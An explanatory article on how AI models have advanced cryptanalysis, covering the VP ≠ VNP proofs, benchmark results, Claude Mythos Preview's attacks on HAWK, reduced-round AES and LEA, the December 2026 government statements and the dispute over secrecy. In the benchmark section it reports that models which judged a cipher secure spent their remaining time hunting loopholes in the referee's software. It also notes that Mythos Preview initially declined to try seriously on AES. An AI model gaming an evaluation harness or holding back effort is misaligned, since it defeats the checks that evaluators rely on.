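On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains the conjecture with a formula from school. A 2×2 grid of numbers with rows a, b and c, d has the determinant ad − bc. Changing the minus to a plus gives the permanent, ad + bc. For larger grids, both are sums of many products, more than six billion for a 13×13 grid. The minus signs allow shortcuts that make determinants quick to compute, and nobody had found similar shortcuts for permanents.

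Valiant's class VP contains families of formulas that a computer can evaluate with a modest number of additions and multiplications. VNP is a wider class that includes the permanent. The new proofs establish that VP ≠ VNP, so no computer can evaluate the permanent with a modest number of these operations. Both companies also provided machine-checked versions in Lean.

The proof shows that something is hard, so it doesn't break any encryption, but it doesn't make any encryption secure either. It covers only machines that add and multiply, while an attacker's computer can also inspect individual bits and choose its next step based on them. A hard function also isn't necessarily one-way. The permanent, for example, is hard for everyone to compute, including the person who would want to encrypt with it. Anthropic's paper states that it leaves P versus NP open.

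The result does remove one way in which P ≠ NP might have failed. Peter Bürgisser had shown that VP = VNP would imply something very close to P = NP, assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. The result may also supply methods for proving P ≠ NP. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Aaronson felt for the first time that such a proof might not be far off. РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Varun Kanade of Oxford thought it would probably still need new approaches. Even with a proof of P ≠ NP, cryptographers would still have to prove that one-way functions exist.

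### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In his 1995 paper *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities into five worlds. He compared them by imagining a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Carl Friedrich Gauss with a problem Gauss cannot solve. Grouse must be able to show the class the answer afterwards.

| World | What is true there | What Grouse can do | What survives |
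|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly so | Nothing, since Gauss can solve whatever Grouse can check | One-time pads and physical identification |
| Heuristica | Hard problems exist, but finding one is itself hard | Spend a week finding a problem that would take Gauss more than a day | In practice, the same as in Algorithmica |
| Pessiland | Typical problems can be hard, but one-way functions do not exist | Set problems that neither of them can solve | Again the same |
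| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers cannot agree on a secret in public | Set a problem to which he knows the answer | Symmetric ciphers, hashes and signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | Agree aloud with a favourite pupil on a problem that only the two of them can solve | Every kind of cryptography in use now |

Heuristica does not help encryption because attackers will spend much more time working on a problem than users will spend creating it. Pessiland has plenty of hard problems, but a problem that nobody can answer cannot be used to distinguish a legitimate user from an eavesdropper.

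Some researchers have looked for a weaker fallback, "fine-grained" cryptography, in which breaking a system might take only the square or cube of the effort of using it. But Nogler, Sheffield and Xi (2026), drawing on earlier work, explain in *Breaking Fine-Grained Cryptography (and How We Might Fix It)* that this fallback also loses one of its main candidate foundations if one-way functions do not exist.

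A better mathematician could discover which of Impagliazzo's worlds we live in, but could not change it. Impagliazzo assumed for simplicity that if a fast algorithm exists, the inhabitants know it. Without that assumption, we could be living in Algorithmica and still have working encryption because nobody has found the algorithm. The danger would begin when an attacker found it, perhaps long before anyone else knew.

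Our world looks like Cryptomania, but Impagliazzo called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". In 1995, every public-key scheme that cryptographers trusted depended on factoring or a closely related problem. They now also trust schemes based on other problems, but only a few.

### Schneier's aliens

Schneier's remark about aliens with better mathematics comes from *Cryptography after the Aliens Land* (2018), which explains why he would expect symmetric ciphers to outlast public-key methods. A public key has to conceal some structure that its owner can use to undo the encryption, and an attacker may discover that structure. Few mathematical problems have a suitable structure. A symmetric cipher doesn't need one, because both sides have the same key and the recipient runs the steps backwards. Its designer can keep scrambling the data in ways that avoid simple algebra.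 Schneier called the result "nonlinear muddle" and suggested an AES variant with 512-bit keys and 128 rounds, compared with 14 in AES-256. He expected this variant to be secure for as long as computers are made of matter, unless mathematics is fundamentally different from what we think.

AI Frontiers adds that many different ways of scrambling data seem hard to undo, so it would be very surprising if there were a shortcut for undoing every one of them.

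This argument relies on the variety of designs, so it is weaker if they are more alike than they look. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced collisions (pairs of inputs with the same fingerprint) in the hash functions MD4, MD5, HAVAL-128 and RIPEMD. All four seemed to scramble their inputs thoroughly, but they shared a style of construction, so one set of ideas worked against them all. Designers also test new ciphers mainly against known attacks, so a new kind of attack could affect many ciphers that had passed the same tests. A practical algorithm for NP problems would reverse any scrambling function, whatever its design. Levin constructed a single function such that, if anyone can reverse it efficiently, no one-way functions exist.

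A defender can combine several unrelated ciphers so that breaking one, or one family of them, is not enough to read a message. Each cipher generates a stream of random-looking bits from its own key, and the sender adds all the streams to the message. If even one stream is indistinguishable from random bits, so is the total, and an attacker therefore has to break every cipher used. This takes a few times as much computing as one cipher, which most devices could handle. Combining ciphers gives no protection in the first three worlds.

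The usual view that symmetric encryption is safer than public-key encryption from mathematical advances seems right, although nobody has proved it. A few good ideas might make public-key encryption impossible, but ending symmetric encryption would take a method that broke almost any cipher a designer could devise.

### Is AI the better mathematician?

A September 2026 essay in AI Frontiers proposes that AI might supply those few good ideas. An attack either recovers the key or does not, so a computer can score attempts automatically, as in training models on mathematics and programming. Researchers can also start with a weakened cipher, for example one with fewer rounds, and strengthen it as the model improves. AIs can also outnumber the few hundred specialists in each branch.

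Claude Mythos Preview's attacks on simplified AES and on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, fit this account. Neither affected a system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Automatic scoring helps less, however, when nearly every attempt fails. A model that attacks full-strength AES gets no credit for coming close, and a method that works on seven rounds may not extend to ten. Training on weak versions could therefore make a model very good at breaking them but still unable to break the full cipher.

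The essay's larger claim is that AI has a real chance of showing that every public-key method is breakable. Showing this is much harder than breaking the methods we have. To prove that we live in Minicrypt, someone would have to break every possible way for strangers to agree on a secret, including those nobody has thought of. In 1995 Impagliazzo could not see how to start. The proof would also have to show that one-way functions exist, which would settle P versus NP.

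More plausibly, AI could make public-key encryption unreliable in practice without a grand theorem, by finding a serious flaw in each replacement algorithm within a few years of its adoption. This could happen even if a secure method existed. NIST estimates that new algorithms take 10 to 20 years to come into general use, according to AI Frontiers.

The cryptographer Matthew Green was more hopeful in a July 2026 comment reproduced by Willison (2026). He thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking encryption, because the world is already moving from RSA and elliptic curves to new algorithms based on different problems. Flaws are easier to fix if they are found before a method is widely used, and the methods that survive deserve more confidence. Green said this would not hold if AI undermines all the hard problems, or if we live in Minicrypt, a world where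 public-key encryption is impossible.

Green's optimism and the essay's alarm are therefore compatible. They differ mostly on how likely the exception is, and the results so far cannot settle that. Green was also talking about a public capability, and scrutiny makes everyone safer only if the people who find flaws disclose them, at least to those who can replace the affected method. AI Frontiers notes that intelligence agencies have tended to keep such discoveries secret.

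### Life without public-key encryption

Suppose the exception is true and we live in Minicrypt. Disk encryption would still work. So would hashes and digital signatures, because a one-way function f is enough to build them. To prepare to sign one yes-or-no answer, Alice picks two random numbers, publishes f of each, and labels one "yes" and the other "no". Later she reveals the number that matches her answer. Anyone can check it by applying f, and nobody can forge the other answer without reversing f. Longer messages need more pairs, and practical versions avoid publishing a new set each time.

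AI Frontiers concludes that people could still sign software, update it securely and use cryptocurrencies. They would first have to switch to other signature schemes, since most of today's signatures use RSA or elliptic curves, and an attack on the underlying mathematical problems would break those too.

The first two steps of the website visit would fail, because the browser and server could no longer agree on a key in public. Strangers would have only a weak substitute, which Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s. One side sends a million puzzles, each containing a different key and serial number and taking a million steps to solve. The other side solves one at random and announces its serial number to identify the key. Each side does about a million steps, while an eavesdropper has to solve half a million puzzles on average, or about 5 × 10^11 steps. A laptop could do that in minutes. Raising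 the attacker's work to around 2^80 steps would require sending about 2^40 puzzles, or tens of terabytes, for every conversation.

People who can meet could exchange keys in person by scanning a code from one phone's screen with the other. Their messaging app would then work much as it does now. But nobody could safely message a stranger by username without trusting the company that runs the app.

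Browsing would need an intermediary, because a million people who each wanted a separate key with everyone else would need about 500 billion keys in total. With an intermediary, each person needs only one key, which might come on something like a SIM card. When Alice wants to visit a website, the intermediary makes a fresh key and sends a copy to her and to the site, each encrypted with the key it already shares with the recipient. Schneier points out that Kerberos, a login system from the 1980s, worked without public keys, and that GSM mobile phone networks distribute keys in a similar way on a very large scale.

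The intermediary could also read everything and forge messages from anyone. AI Frontiers compares this to the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip that the US government proposed in the 1990s and whose keys it would have held. Few people adopted the chip, partly because they had alternatives. People would have fewer alternatives in Minicrypt, and the intermediary would be an obvious place to demand identity checks or cut somebody off.

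Splitting the job among several intermediaries would reduce that risk. Schneier imagined five servers that each supply a piece of the key. AI Frontiers suggests a version in which any three of five are enough, so that two can fail without stopping the service. Adi Shamir's secret-sharing scheme of 1979 does this with a curve. Suppose the secret is 7. Alice's device picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and computes one share for each intermediary, keeping remainders on division by 11:

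```
q(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x^2
shares:  q(1) = 1   q(2) = 10   q(3) = 1   q(4) = 7   q(5) = 6
from the first three:  3×1 − 3×10 + 1 = −26, which leaves 7
```

Each intermediary passes its share to the website, which needs three shares to recover the secret. Two intermediaries who compare their shares learn nothing about the secret, because for every possible value from 0 to 10, exactly one curve fits that value and both shares. Like the one-time pad, this scheme is secure against unlimited computing power, but the links that carry the shares still depend on ordinary ciphers. If the five intermediaries were in different countries, no single government could compel three of them, though three governments acting together could.

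Even so, people would have to trust that no three intermediaries would collude, which today's end-to-end encryption does not require. Protecting old messages would also be harder. An attacker who recorded the traffic and later stole Alice's long-term keys could read her past conversations, unless her device and the intermediaries kept replacing those keys and destroying the old ones.

Nobody would make these changes if the attacker kept the discovery secret. AI Frontiers therefore proposes agreeing on a protocol, building it into browsers and deciding who governs the intermediaries before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

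## Which encryption methods have AI systems already weakened?

Early in 2026, AI systems did not seem to have weakened any encryption method. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) found that neural networks had become very good at exploiting side channels, for example by working out an AES key from a chip's power use. But large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "fail comprehensively" at attacking the mathematics of ciphers. A test named CipherBank had given 18 of them 2,358 decryption problems. The best model got 45% right, but none solved a problem that properly used AES, RSA or elliptic curves. Mothukuri and Parizi attributed this to how such models work, so they did not expect larger ones to do better.

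The zero was less informative than it looked, because no human cryptographer can read properly encrypted AES text just by looking at it either. Cryptanalysts search a cipher's design for regularities and write programs to exploit them. The review also argued that a language model's network cannot chain together the many steps of a modern cipher. An AI agent, meaning a model that can run commands on a computer, doesn't need to, because it can write a program to carry out those steps.

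By the end of July, an AI model had damaged a proposed signature standard so badly that its designers withdrew it, and improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES. In December, two AI companies said their models had found weaknesses in cryptography in use at the time.

### 191 real ciphers

In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) gave five models the source code of real ciphers, with no weaknesses added for the test, and asked for working attacks. Most of the 191 tasks come from four competitions in which NIST invited cryptographers to propose new standards and attack one another's proposals.

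Tier 1 contains 49 schemes that people already know how to break in practice. Tier 2 contains 142 schemes, including AES. The researchers found no published practical attack on 138 of these, and only slow ones on the other four. They tested the models on the Tier 2 schemes at full strength and in weakened versions with, for example, fewer rounds or shorter keys. A further challenge set contains widely used ciphers with just enough rounds that the best published attack is too slow to run.

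Each task is a game run by a referee, a separate program that holds the key and answers only the requests that the rules allow, such as encrypting a message of the agent's choice. The agent submits an attack script, and the referee runs it again with new keys. In some games the script only has to identify which of two messages the referee encrypted, so guessing would win half the time. The script must therefore win at least 17 times out of 20, which a guesser would manage about once in 800 attempts.

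| Share of schemes broken | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Tier 2, easy | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Tier 2, medium | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Tier 2, hard | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Tier 2, full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

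The Tier 1 scores are hard to interpret because a model's training data may have included the attack. AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, is a cleaner test because the efficient attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The attack applies when a victim uses one secret with many different public values, and the simpler of its two published methods needs about 109 of them. Mythos 5 and an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, each found a way to reduce this to about 24 by cancelling terms between pairs of equations. No model found the more powerful published method, and none succeeded with only 15 values. This looks like real cryptanalysis, though short of the best human work on the problem.

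At full strength, each model broke between 6 and 12 Tier 2 schemes, and together they broke 14. Ten had programming mistakes in their sample code. Two had specifications so vague that a programmer could follow them and still produce an insecure implementation. Only SpoC and KINDI had design flaws, and Fluri and colleagues believe that nobody had reported either flaw before.

SpoC both encrypts messages and detects tampering. It loads the key into an internal state and normally scrambles that state first, but the 128-bit version skips this step when the message and its accompanying data are both empty. An attacker who asks for an empty message and a single-block message to be encrypted can work out the whole internal state as it was after one round of scrambling. Anyone can reverse that scrambling, which reveals the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack independently, using the same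 two requests.

KINDI is a method for agreeing on a shared key. An attacker can send such a system slightly altered messages and learn about the private key from how it reacts. Designers usually prevent this by having the recipient encrypt the decrypted message again and check that it matches what arrived. KINDI's designers skipped that check to save time, because they had a proof that only one encrypted message could lead to any given shared key. The proof was wrong, and Mythos 5 found that small changes to an encrypted message could leave the shared key unchanged. It used this to recover the private key.

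Neither scheme won its competition, so these discoveries did not endanger anyone's data. But they show that a model can find flaws that the designers and reviewers missed, including a false step in a published proof.

None of the models broke SIKE, which people had already broken with a laptop in about an hour. The models usually identified the right kind of attack but ran out of time before turning it into working code. When they judged a full-strength cipher to be secure, most of them spent the remaining time looking for loopholes in the referee's software.

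The results probably understate what AI could do even then. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the work. Their benchmark also excludes theoretical weaknesses, counting only attacks that somebody can actually run.

### The hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years, over two rounds of a NIST competition, before Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in about 60 hours.

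The scheme hides a simple grid of points, or lattice, behind a complicated description. In two dimensions the grid could be ordinary squared paper. The owner secretly picks two long steps, u = (1, 2) and v = (2, 3), which together can still reach every point on the paper. The owner then publishes only the squared length of each step and their dot product, a number that depends on the angle between them:

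```
u·u = 5      u·v = 8      v·v = 13
```

An attacker wants to find the short steps along the sides of the squares. This means finding whole numbers a and b for which au + bv has length 1:

```
5a^2 + 16ab + 13b^2 = 1

a = −3, b = 2:     45 − 96 + 52 = 1
a = 2,  b = −1:    20 − 32 + 13 = 1
```

The steps −3u + 2v and 2u − v are therefore two sides of a square, so the attacker has found the grid. Trial and error is enough in this small example, but HAWK's lattices have hundreds of dimensions, so there are far too many combinations to try.

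A symmetry can shorten the search. For example, if you turn squared paper by 90 degrees, the grid lands on itself. An attacker who knew what this turn did to u and v would need to find only one short step, because turning it would give the other. Mythos Preview discovered an efficient way to find a suitable symmetry of HAWK's lattice. Earlier research had proved that such a method would help an attacker, but had left open whether one existed.

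Anthropic estimates that the discovery effectively halves the length of a HAWK key. For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected number of steps needed to recover the private key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. The researchers published code that carries out the attack. The number of steps still rises exponentially with key size, so larger HAWK keys remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the original security but remove much of the reason for choosing HAWK. The designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to Ivezic. The symmetry is specific to HAWK and does not weaken lattice-based cryptography in general.

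The work cost about $100,000 in model usage. One researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattices, supervised it and mostly advised on matters such as note-keeping and software. Several copies of the model worked together. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and made it work. People also drop good ideas, but they rarely have a colleague with time to pursue every one.

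### Seven rounds of AES

Cryptographers measure the safety margin of AES-128 by attacking versions with fewer than its usual 10 rounds. The best published attacks take roughly 2^16 steps for 5 rounds, 2^40 for 6 and 2^100 for 7, according to Fluri and colleagues.

Mythos Preview improved a chosen-plaintext attack on the 7-round version. In this type of attack, the attacker picks messages, has the victim's device encrypt them all with the same unknown key, and studies the results. Choosing the messages lets the attacker submit several that are almost identical and see how the small differences spread.

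The attack also uses a trick known as "meet in the middle", which saves time by using more memory. Suppose a cipher has two stages, each with its own 20-bit key. Trying every pair of keys would take 2^40 steps. Instead, the attacker runs a known message through the first stage with all 2^20 possible keys and stores the results in a table. The attacker then takes the encrypted message, undoes the second stage with each of its 2^20 possible keys and looks for the result in the table. A match reveals both keys after only about 2^21 steps. (A second known message rules out coincidences.)

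In the earlier attack on 7-round AES, one stage had to try all 256 values of an unknown byte and look each of them up in the table. Mythos Preview found a way to label the entries so that the label is the same for all 256 values. A simple analogy is a list of numbers to which somebody has added an unknown constant:

```
original list     5   9   12      gaps: 4, 3
with 7 added     12  16   19      gaps: 4, 3
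```

An attacker who stores the gaps doesn't have to guess the constant. The real label, which Mythos Preview named the "Möbius Bridge", is more complicated and takes longer to compute than the old one. The model made up for this with several other improvements, and the final attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, depending on how one measures running time.

That speed-up reduces the work of an attack by 8 to 10 bits. Going from 6 rounds to 7 adds about 60 bits, and full AES-128 has 10 rounds. Even the 7-round attack is far from practical, because it builds on work that assumes the victim will encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. At 16 bytes per message, a device encrypting 10 billion bytes a second would need about 2 × 10^15 years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe.

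How Mythos Preview reached the result may matter more for the future than the result itself. At first it would not seriously try, and wrote that it had found nothing because "there's nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher. A researcher told it to look for genuinely new ideas, and over the next few days sent three more short messages to stop it from settling for simple attacks or switching to an easier cipher. None of these messages contained cryptography. The model found its main idea after three days and produced about a billion tokens (chunks of text) in total. This project also cost roughly $100,000.

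### LEA, and the work of checking an attack

LEA is a 24-round cipher for small, low-power devices and forms part of an international standard. The best previous published attack on 13 rounds required 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps of work, so nobody could run it. Mythos Preview found a 13-round attack that needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages, or about 17 gigabytes, and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. In July, Anthropic was still working out why some keys are harder to recover than others and whether the attack extends to 14 rounds.

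This is a much larger jump than the one against AES, though LEA still has 11 more rounds than the attack can break. The model also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a finalist in the competition that AES won. Its gains against the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1 were less than tenfold. Anthropic suspects that the biggest surprises will come from the many ciphers that have been studied less than AES.

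Researchers can check the attack on LEA by picking a random key and seeing whether the program recovers it. Nobody could ever finish running the AES attack, so researchers have to check its argument line by line. Mythos Preview took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. They were not cryptographers and had to learn much of the subject as they went. Anthropic predicts that human checking will soon delay academic cryptography, as it already delays the repair of software flaws.

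An attacker would not have this problem, because recovering the key shows that a useful attack works. The delay mainly affects theoretical results, which give defenders an early warning.

### What the companies and governments have confirmed

In July, Anthropic was able to publish its attacks on HAWK and 7-round AES in full because no system in use relied on either. The weaknesses that became known in December are in cryptography that people use every day, and the companies that found them are withholding the details.

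The US National Security Agency, which both makes and breaks codes, made the first official statement on 2 December 2026. It announced that "SI companies" had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use (NSA, 2026). SI stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for advanced AI. The agency described these discoveries, along with the prospect of quantum computers, as a significant threat.

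On the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies issued a joint statement that sounded calmer. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), they said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The two announcements are consistent, since a threat can be serious without being both immediate and widespread. The agencies said they were hurrying because of the pace of AI. They expect these capabilities to spread, including to criminals and hostile states, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

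The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not say which algorithms, or whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to exploit the discovery, and said people should not worry about their bank accounts. The agency had heard about the discovery from the NSA through classified channels, so its confirmation is more a second expert opinion than a separate source.

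On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so fixing bugs in the code will not remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the theoretical papers on lattices that Anthropic had published on 30 November. The companies named no algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

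The *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, which uses 2,048-bit keys, according to the news site Bloomingbit. However, an attack can make a key much weaker without breaking it.

### Why suspicion fell on P-256

Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. One clue is that everyone involved recommends post-quantum cryptography, which replaces the public-key methods and leaves symmetric ciphers such as AES in place. This suggests that the weakness is in a public-key method, although the US government was already promoting post-quantum cryptography because of quantum computers.

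Many cryptographers suspect P-256, an elliptic curve with 256-bit keys. Elliptic-curve methods use a rule for "adding" two points on a curve to get a third. A toy version uses the equation y^2 = x^3 + 2x + 2, keeping only remainders on division by 17, and starts from the public point G = (5, 1). The rule gives:

```
2G = (6, 3)    3G = (10, 6)    4G = (3, 1)    5G = (9, 16)
```

To agree on a secret, a browser might pick the private number 3 and send (10, 6), while the website picks 5 and sends (9, 16). The browser adds together three copies of the website's point, and the website adds together five copies of the browser's. Both arrive at 15G, which is (3, 16). An eavesdropper sees the two points they sent but has to work out how many times each side added G.

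This curve has only 19 points, counting a special "zero" point, so anyone can list them all. P-256 has about 2^256 points. The best published method of breaking it with ordinary computers takes roughly the square root of that number of steps, or 2^128.

Alfred Menezes, an emeritus professor at the University of Waterloo, and Filippo Valsorda, who founded an open-source software company, pointed to P-256, according to CNA. They and other experts were looking for clues in the NSA's statements. In its guidance, the agency tells operators of sensitive government systems to remove several methods, including some that websites use widely. But the NSA had dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015, so its absence in 2026 is weak evidence of a new attack. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA does not say in the guidance that anyone has broken or weakened these methods. The agency also suggests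 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet upgrade, which would be strange advice if RSA had been broken at every key size.

Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gave a broader hint. He said AI companies had briefed him, and when someone online asked what was affected, he replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography" (Gongora, *Digital security*). Prince knows more than most people who are guessing, but his answer is advice about what to plan for, and it would be sensible even if the companies had weakened only one of the two.

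### What the browser makers did

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had to choose its response without being told the nature of the discoveries, its engineers write in *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*. They nonetheless "understand" that there has been a substantial advance, using ordinary computers, against at least one widely deployed public-key system. They assume that a well-resourced state could now attack such a system, which they say would be an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets. That would fit the US agencies' careful wording.

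No company or government has publicly confirmed that the advance is classical. If Mozilla is right, it matters a great deal to anyone who hoped to wait for quantum computers before replacing their encryption.

Firefox will continue to prefer a hybrid of a post-quantum method and an elliptic curve. When a website does not support the hybrid, Firefox will favour P-384 over the smaller curves P-256 and X25519. P-384 offers about 192 bits of security against the best published attacks. Mozilla has no way to tell whether the new attack gets much slower as curves grow. If it does, the switch will delay a successful attack; otherwise, the larger curve will hardly help.

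Google went further on 4 December, announcing in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that it plans for Chrome to stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256 from 15 March 2027. Anyone who visits a website whose certificate depends on such a key will then see a full-page warning, and the site's operator will need a new certificate from an authority with a different kind of key. Google also urges websites to stop using P-256 for their own keys, but has set no deadline.

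An attacker who could recover P-256 keys would have good reason to start with certificate authorities. If each key cost tens of millions of dollars to recover, few website keys would be worth the money, but a certificate authority's key would let the attacker create convincing certificates for any site. A security executive told CNA that more than 60 authorities use P-256, and that a little over half of the hundreds of millions of certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key.

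Google's post cites "increased urgency" and "emerging attacks" without saying that P-256 is weak. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, saw no sign that the browser makers believed anyone had a practical attack on P-256. But three months is very little time for a change of this kind, and quantum computers alone don't easily explain such a short schedule. The most reasonable reading is that P-256 may well be affected and that nobody outside a small group knows how badly.

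### Rumours

Some of the other stories had much less evidence behind them. On 25 November, before any official announcement, Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the AI companies were "sitting on one or more bombshells", and predicted that some would break cryptosystems in use. He was right that the companies were holding something back, but it is still unknown whether any of it breaks a deployed system rather than just weakening one. Mowshowitz thinks much of the early panic came from people who misread this prediction as a report.

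Four days later Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, said he had been told about a forthcoming Anthropic paper and posted a hash of its title. The hash was meant to let him prove later that he had known the title, without revealing it in the meantime. Someone had recovered the title by the next morning. A hash hides its input only if the input is hard to guess, because anyone can hash their guesses and compare the results. The paper was one of those on lattices, which Anthropic had no plans to use against anyone's encryption.

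On 4 December Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive, spread a false story that someone had proved P = BQP. Such a proof would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem quantum computers can, including factoring. Mark Chen of OpenAI publicly denied the story.

### The dispute over keeping the results secret

Cryptographers normally publish attacks, since a cipher earns trust by surviving them. Anthropic followed this custom with HAWK, telling the designers in June and the public in July, and the designers could withdraw the scheme before anybody depended on it. Elliptic curves are already used across the internet and can't be replaced in a day. Anthropic had anticipated this problem in July, when it asked how researchers should respond if a model found a flaw with immediate consequences.

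In December both companies chose to tell the US government and keep their methods secret. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to replace vulnerable systems. Their statement also cites Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Goldwasser's point is a good reason to do the research, but if adversaries can make the same discoveries, withholding the methods only delays them. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months. It is unclear from their statement whether they found the same ones, but a third group with comparable models could presumably find something too. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that hackers have recently got into AI companies, so they might also steal the attacks. The companies say they have restricted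 access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

Some of the criticism concerns the lattice papers, which Anthropic showed to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing them. The mathematician Elliot Glazer called the weeks of secrecy shameful, because the results posed no practical danger and the silence caused needless panic. Mowshowitz replied that critics had wrongly assumed nothing else was going on. Both have a point, since secrecy about a harmless result encourages people to imagine something worse, but outsiders could not have known which results were harmless until somebody checked them.

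A stronger objection to the December secrecy is that some defenders don't know what to fix. Cloudflare's chief executive received a briefing, but Mozilla, which has its own cryptography team and has to protect everyone who uses Firefox, did not learn what the weakness was and may be strengthening the wrong thing. But even naming the affected algorithm could help attackers by showing them where to direct their own models. The browser makers' move away from P-256 may already have given them that hint, in which case the secrecy now protects less than it did.

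The Cryptography Incident Review Group, more than 20 cryptographers who came together to assess the lattice papers, asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. This would help outsiders judge which ciphers to trust. Ciphers earn trust when capable people fail to break them, but the most capable attackers are now AI models, and nobody outside the companies hears about their failures. However, a full list of the systems that resisted would also reveal which ones had not, so the companies could hardly publish it before those systems had been replaced.

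## What would a quantum computer add, and how soon?

No quantum computer is yet large enough to break RSA and elliptic curves, but an attacker who had one could break them without new mathematics, using a method Peter Shor published in 1994. This is true whether or not exploiting the weaknesses announced in December 2026 requires a quantum computer.

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. A bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a combination of both, called a superposition. A set of n qubits can be in a superposition of all 2^n strings of n bits. Reading the qubits gives only one of these strings, at random, and destroys the rest, so the common claim that the machine tries every answer at once is misleading. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out before the qubits are read, which requires a problem with the right kind of pattern, such as factoring.

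### Factoring 15 with Shor's algorithm

To factor 15, pick a number that has no factor in common with it, such as 7, and take the remainders of its powers on division by 15:

```
7^1 -> 7    7^2 -> 4    7^3 -> 13    7^4 -> 1
7^5 -> 7    7^6 -> 4    7^7 -> 13    7^8 -> 1
```

The remainders repeat every four steps, so the period is 4. Since 7^4 leaves 1, the number 7^4 − 1 is a multiple of 15, and it splits in two:

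```
7^4 − 1 = (7^2 − 1) × (7^2 + 1) = 48 × 50
gcd(48, 15) = 3        gcd(50, 15) = 5
```

The sieves also work by finding two squares that leave the same remainder. Some starting numbers fail, for example because their period is odd, but at least half work for an RSA key.

An ordinary computer can do everything here except find the period when n is large. For a 2,048-bit key the period can be hundreds of digits long, so nobody could list the remainders until they repeat. The quantum computer finds it as follows:

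1. It puts four qubits into an equal superposition of the exponents 0 to 15.
2. It computes the remainder of 7^x into a second group of qubits. One calculation covers the whole superposition.
3. It reads the second group. If the result is 4, the first group now contains only the exponents that lead to 4, which are 2, 6, 10 and 14.
4. Reading an exponent now would be useless, because it would give one of these at random. The machine instead applies a quantum Fourier transform, which makes every result cancel out except multiples of 16/4, namely 0, 4, 8 and 12.
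5. It reads the first group and divides by 16. A result of 4 or 12 gives 1/4 or 3/4, and the denominator is the period. A result of 0 or 8 doesn't give the full period, so the machine runs again.

Longer RSA keys are little help against a quantum computer. Gidney (2025) estimates in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* that going from a 2,048-bit key to an 8,192-bit one multiplies the number of resource-intensive quantum operations by about 40. The same change multiplies the work of the number field sieve, a classical factoring method, by about 2^92.

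Shor's algorithm also works on elliptic curves. On the toy curve described earlier, the browser's public point (10, 6) was 3G, and the eavesdropper wanted to find the 3. Consider the sum of a copies of G and b copies of (10, 6). Raising a by 3 and lowering b by 1 leaves the sum unchanged. The quantum computer finds this repeating pattern, which reveals the private number. Elliptic-curve keys are shorter than RSA keys, so breaking them takes a smaller quantum computer, and they will probably fall first. (Nobody knows how to use Shor's algorithm on the lattice problems behind the new standards, though a different quantum attack on lattices appeared in November 2026.)

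### Grover's algorithm and AES

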